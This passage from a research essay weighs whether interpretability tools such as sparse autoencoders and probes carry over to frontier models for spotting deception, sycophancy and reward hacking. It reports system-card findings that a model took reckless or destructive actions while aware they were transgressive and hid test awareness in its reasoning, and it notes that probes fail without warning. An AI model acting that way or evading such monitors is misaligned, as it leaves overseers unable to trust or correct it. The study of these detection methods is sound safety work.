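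Deception also appears in text in two ways, as a subject and as a model's own behavior. Novels and news reports are full of people who deceive, so an SAE should easily find a feature for deception as a subject. Text in which a model deceives its user is much rarer, and the results on sycophancy suggest that tools for a model's own behavior are harder to transfer to new systems. This evidence can't separate the effect of a concept's danger from the effect of its rarity. That would require an experiment comparing dangerous concepts with harmless ones that are equally rare.

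### Frontier models

Much of the public evidence about the most capable models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a middle layer of the model after the model had been through some of its later training. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4b* of the notes, Anthropic also used features for deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) to monitor samples of the model's output during its later training.

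This is good evidence that the method carries over to a frontier model. It doesn't show that catalogues of features carry over, because the SAE and its features were new. As usual, the labels may not describe the features accurately, and finding some relevant features doesn't show how many others are missing.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". It also reported that the model doesn't always mention in its reasoning that it may be taking part in a test. If these findings are correct, reading the model's output would have missed them. But outsiders can't repeat the analyses, because the model's weights aren't public.

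Behavior still plays a large part in such assessments. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, as it had already discussed in an August risk report. In November, Anthropic announced newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the April and June results already describe older systems.

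Published work on frontier models shows mainly that researchers can find and use some features. The repeated runs, random controls and comparisons between models come almost entirely from much smaller open models. The tests of moving probes and steering vectors mostly used models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, apart from the one Llama model with 70 billion. The studies of latent reasoning used models with up to 8 billion, and the two feature-by-feature comparisons before and after RL used models with fewer than 2 billion.

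### The cases for and against expecting transfer

One reason to expect findings to carry over is that models learn from similar text. Karkada and colleagues argue that the statistics of language produce shapes such as the circle of months. If so, any model that predicts the same language well should form these shapes, whatever its design. In tests that moved interpretability tools between models, researchers also found similarities in how the models represent concepts such as truthfulness, even across model families from different companies.

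One reply is that RL rewards results rather than text prediction, so a model with enough RL could depart from those statistics. Du and colleagues found that RL mostly strengthened existing features, which suggests that findings may transfer. But their longer run also improved reasoning, and nobody has published a similar comparison for a training run near commercial scale.

A second reply is that all the models in these tests are contemporaries. Nearly all are transformers, trained on similar text by developers who copy one another's methods. Moving a probe from Llama to Qwen therefore tests transfer between similar models, but the question is whether findings carry over to later systems. The move from recurrent networks to transformers is a better precedent, and in that case regularities and methods carried over much better than catalogues of features.

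The main practical argument against relying on transfer is that tools can fail without warning. The probe that scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS still produced a number for every input. For common properties, checking each transferred tool on labelled examples from the new model largely solves this problem. A few dozen examples may be enough.

Probes for rare behavior are hard to test because a well-behaved model provides few examples of it. When Bakker and Louizos tested probes for unsafe answers on three newer models, only 1.0 to 4.8 percent of the answers to one set of prompts were unsafe, and the estimates of accuracy became very imprecise. Researchers can produce more examples by training or prompting a model to misbehave, but then they have to assume that a probe that works on staged misbehavior will also work on misbehavior that occurs naturally.
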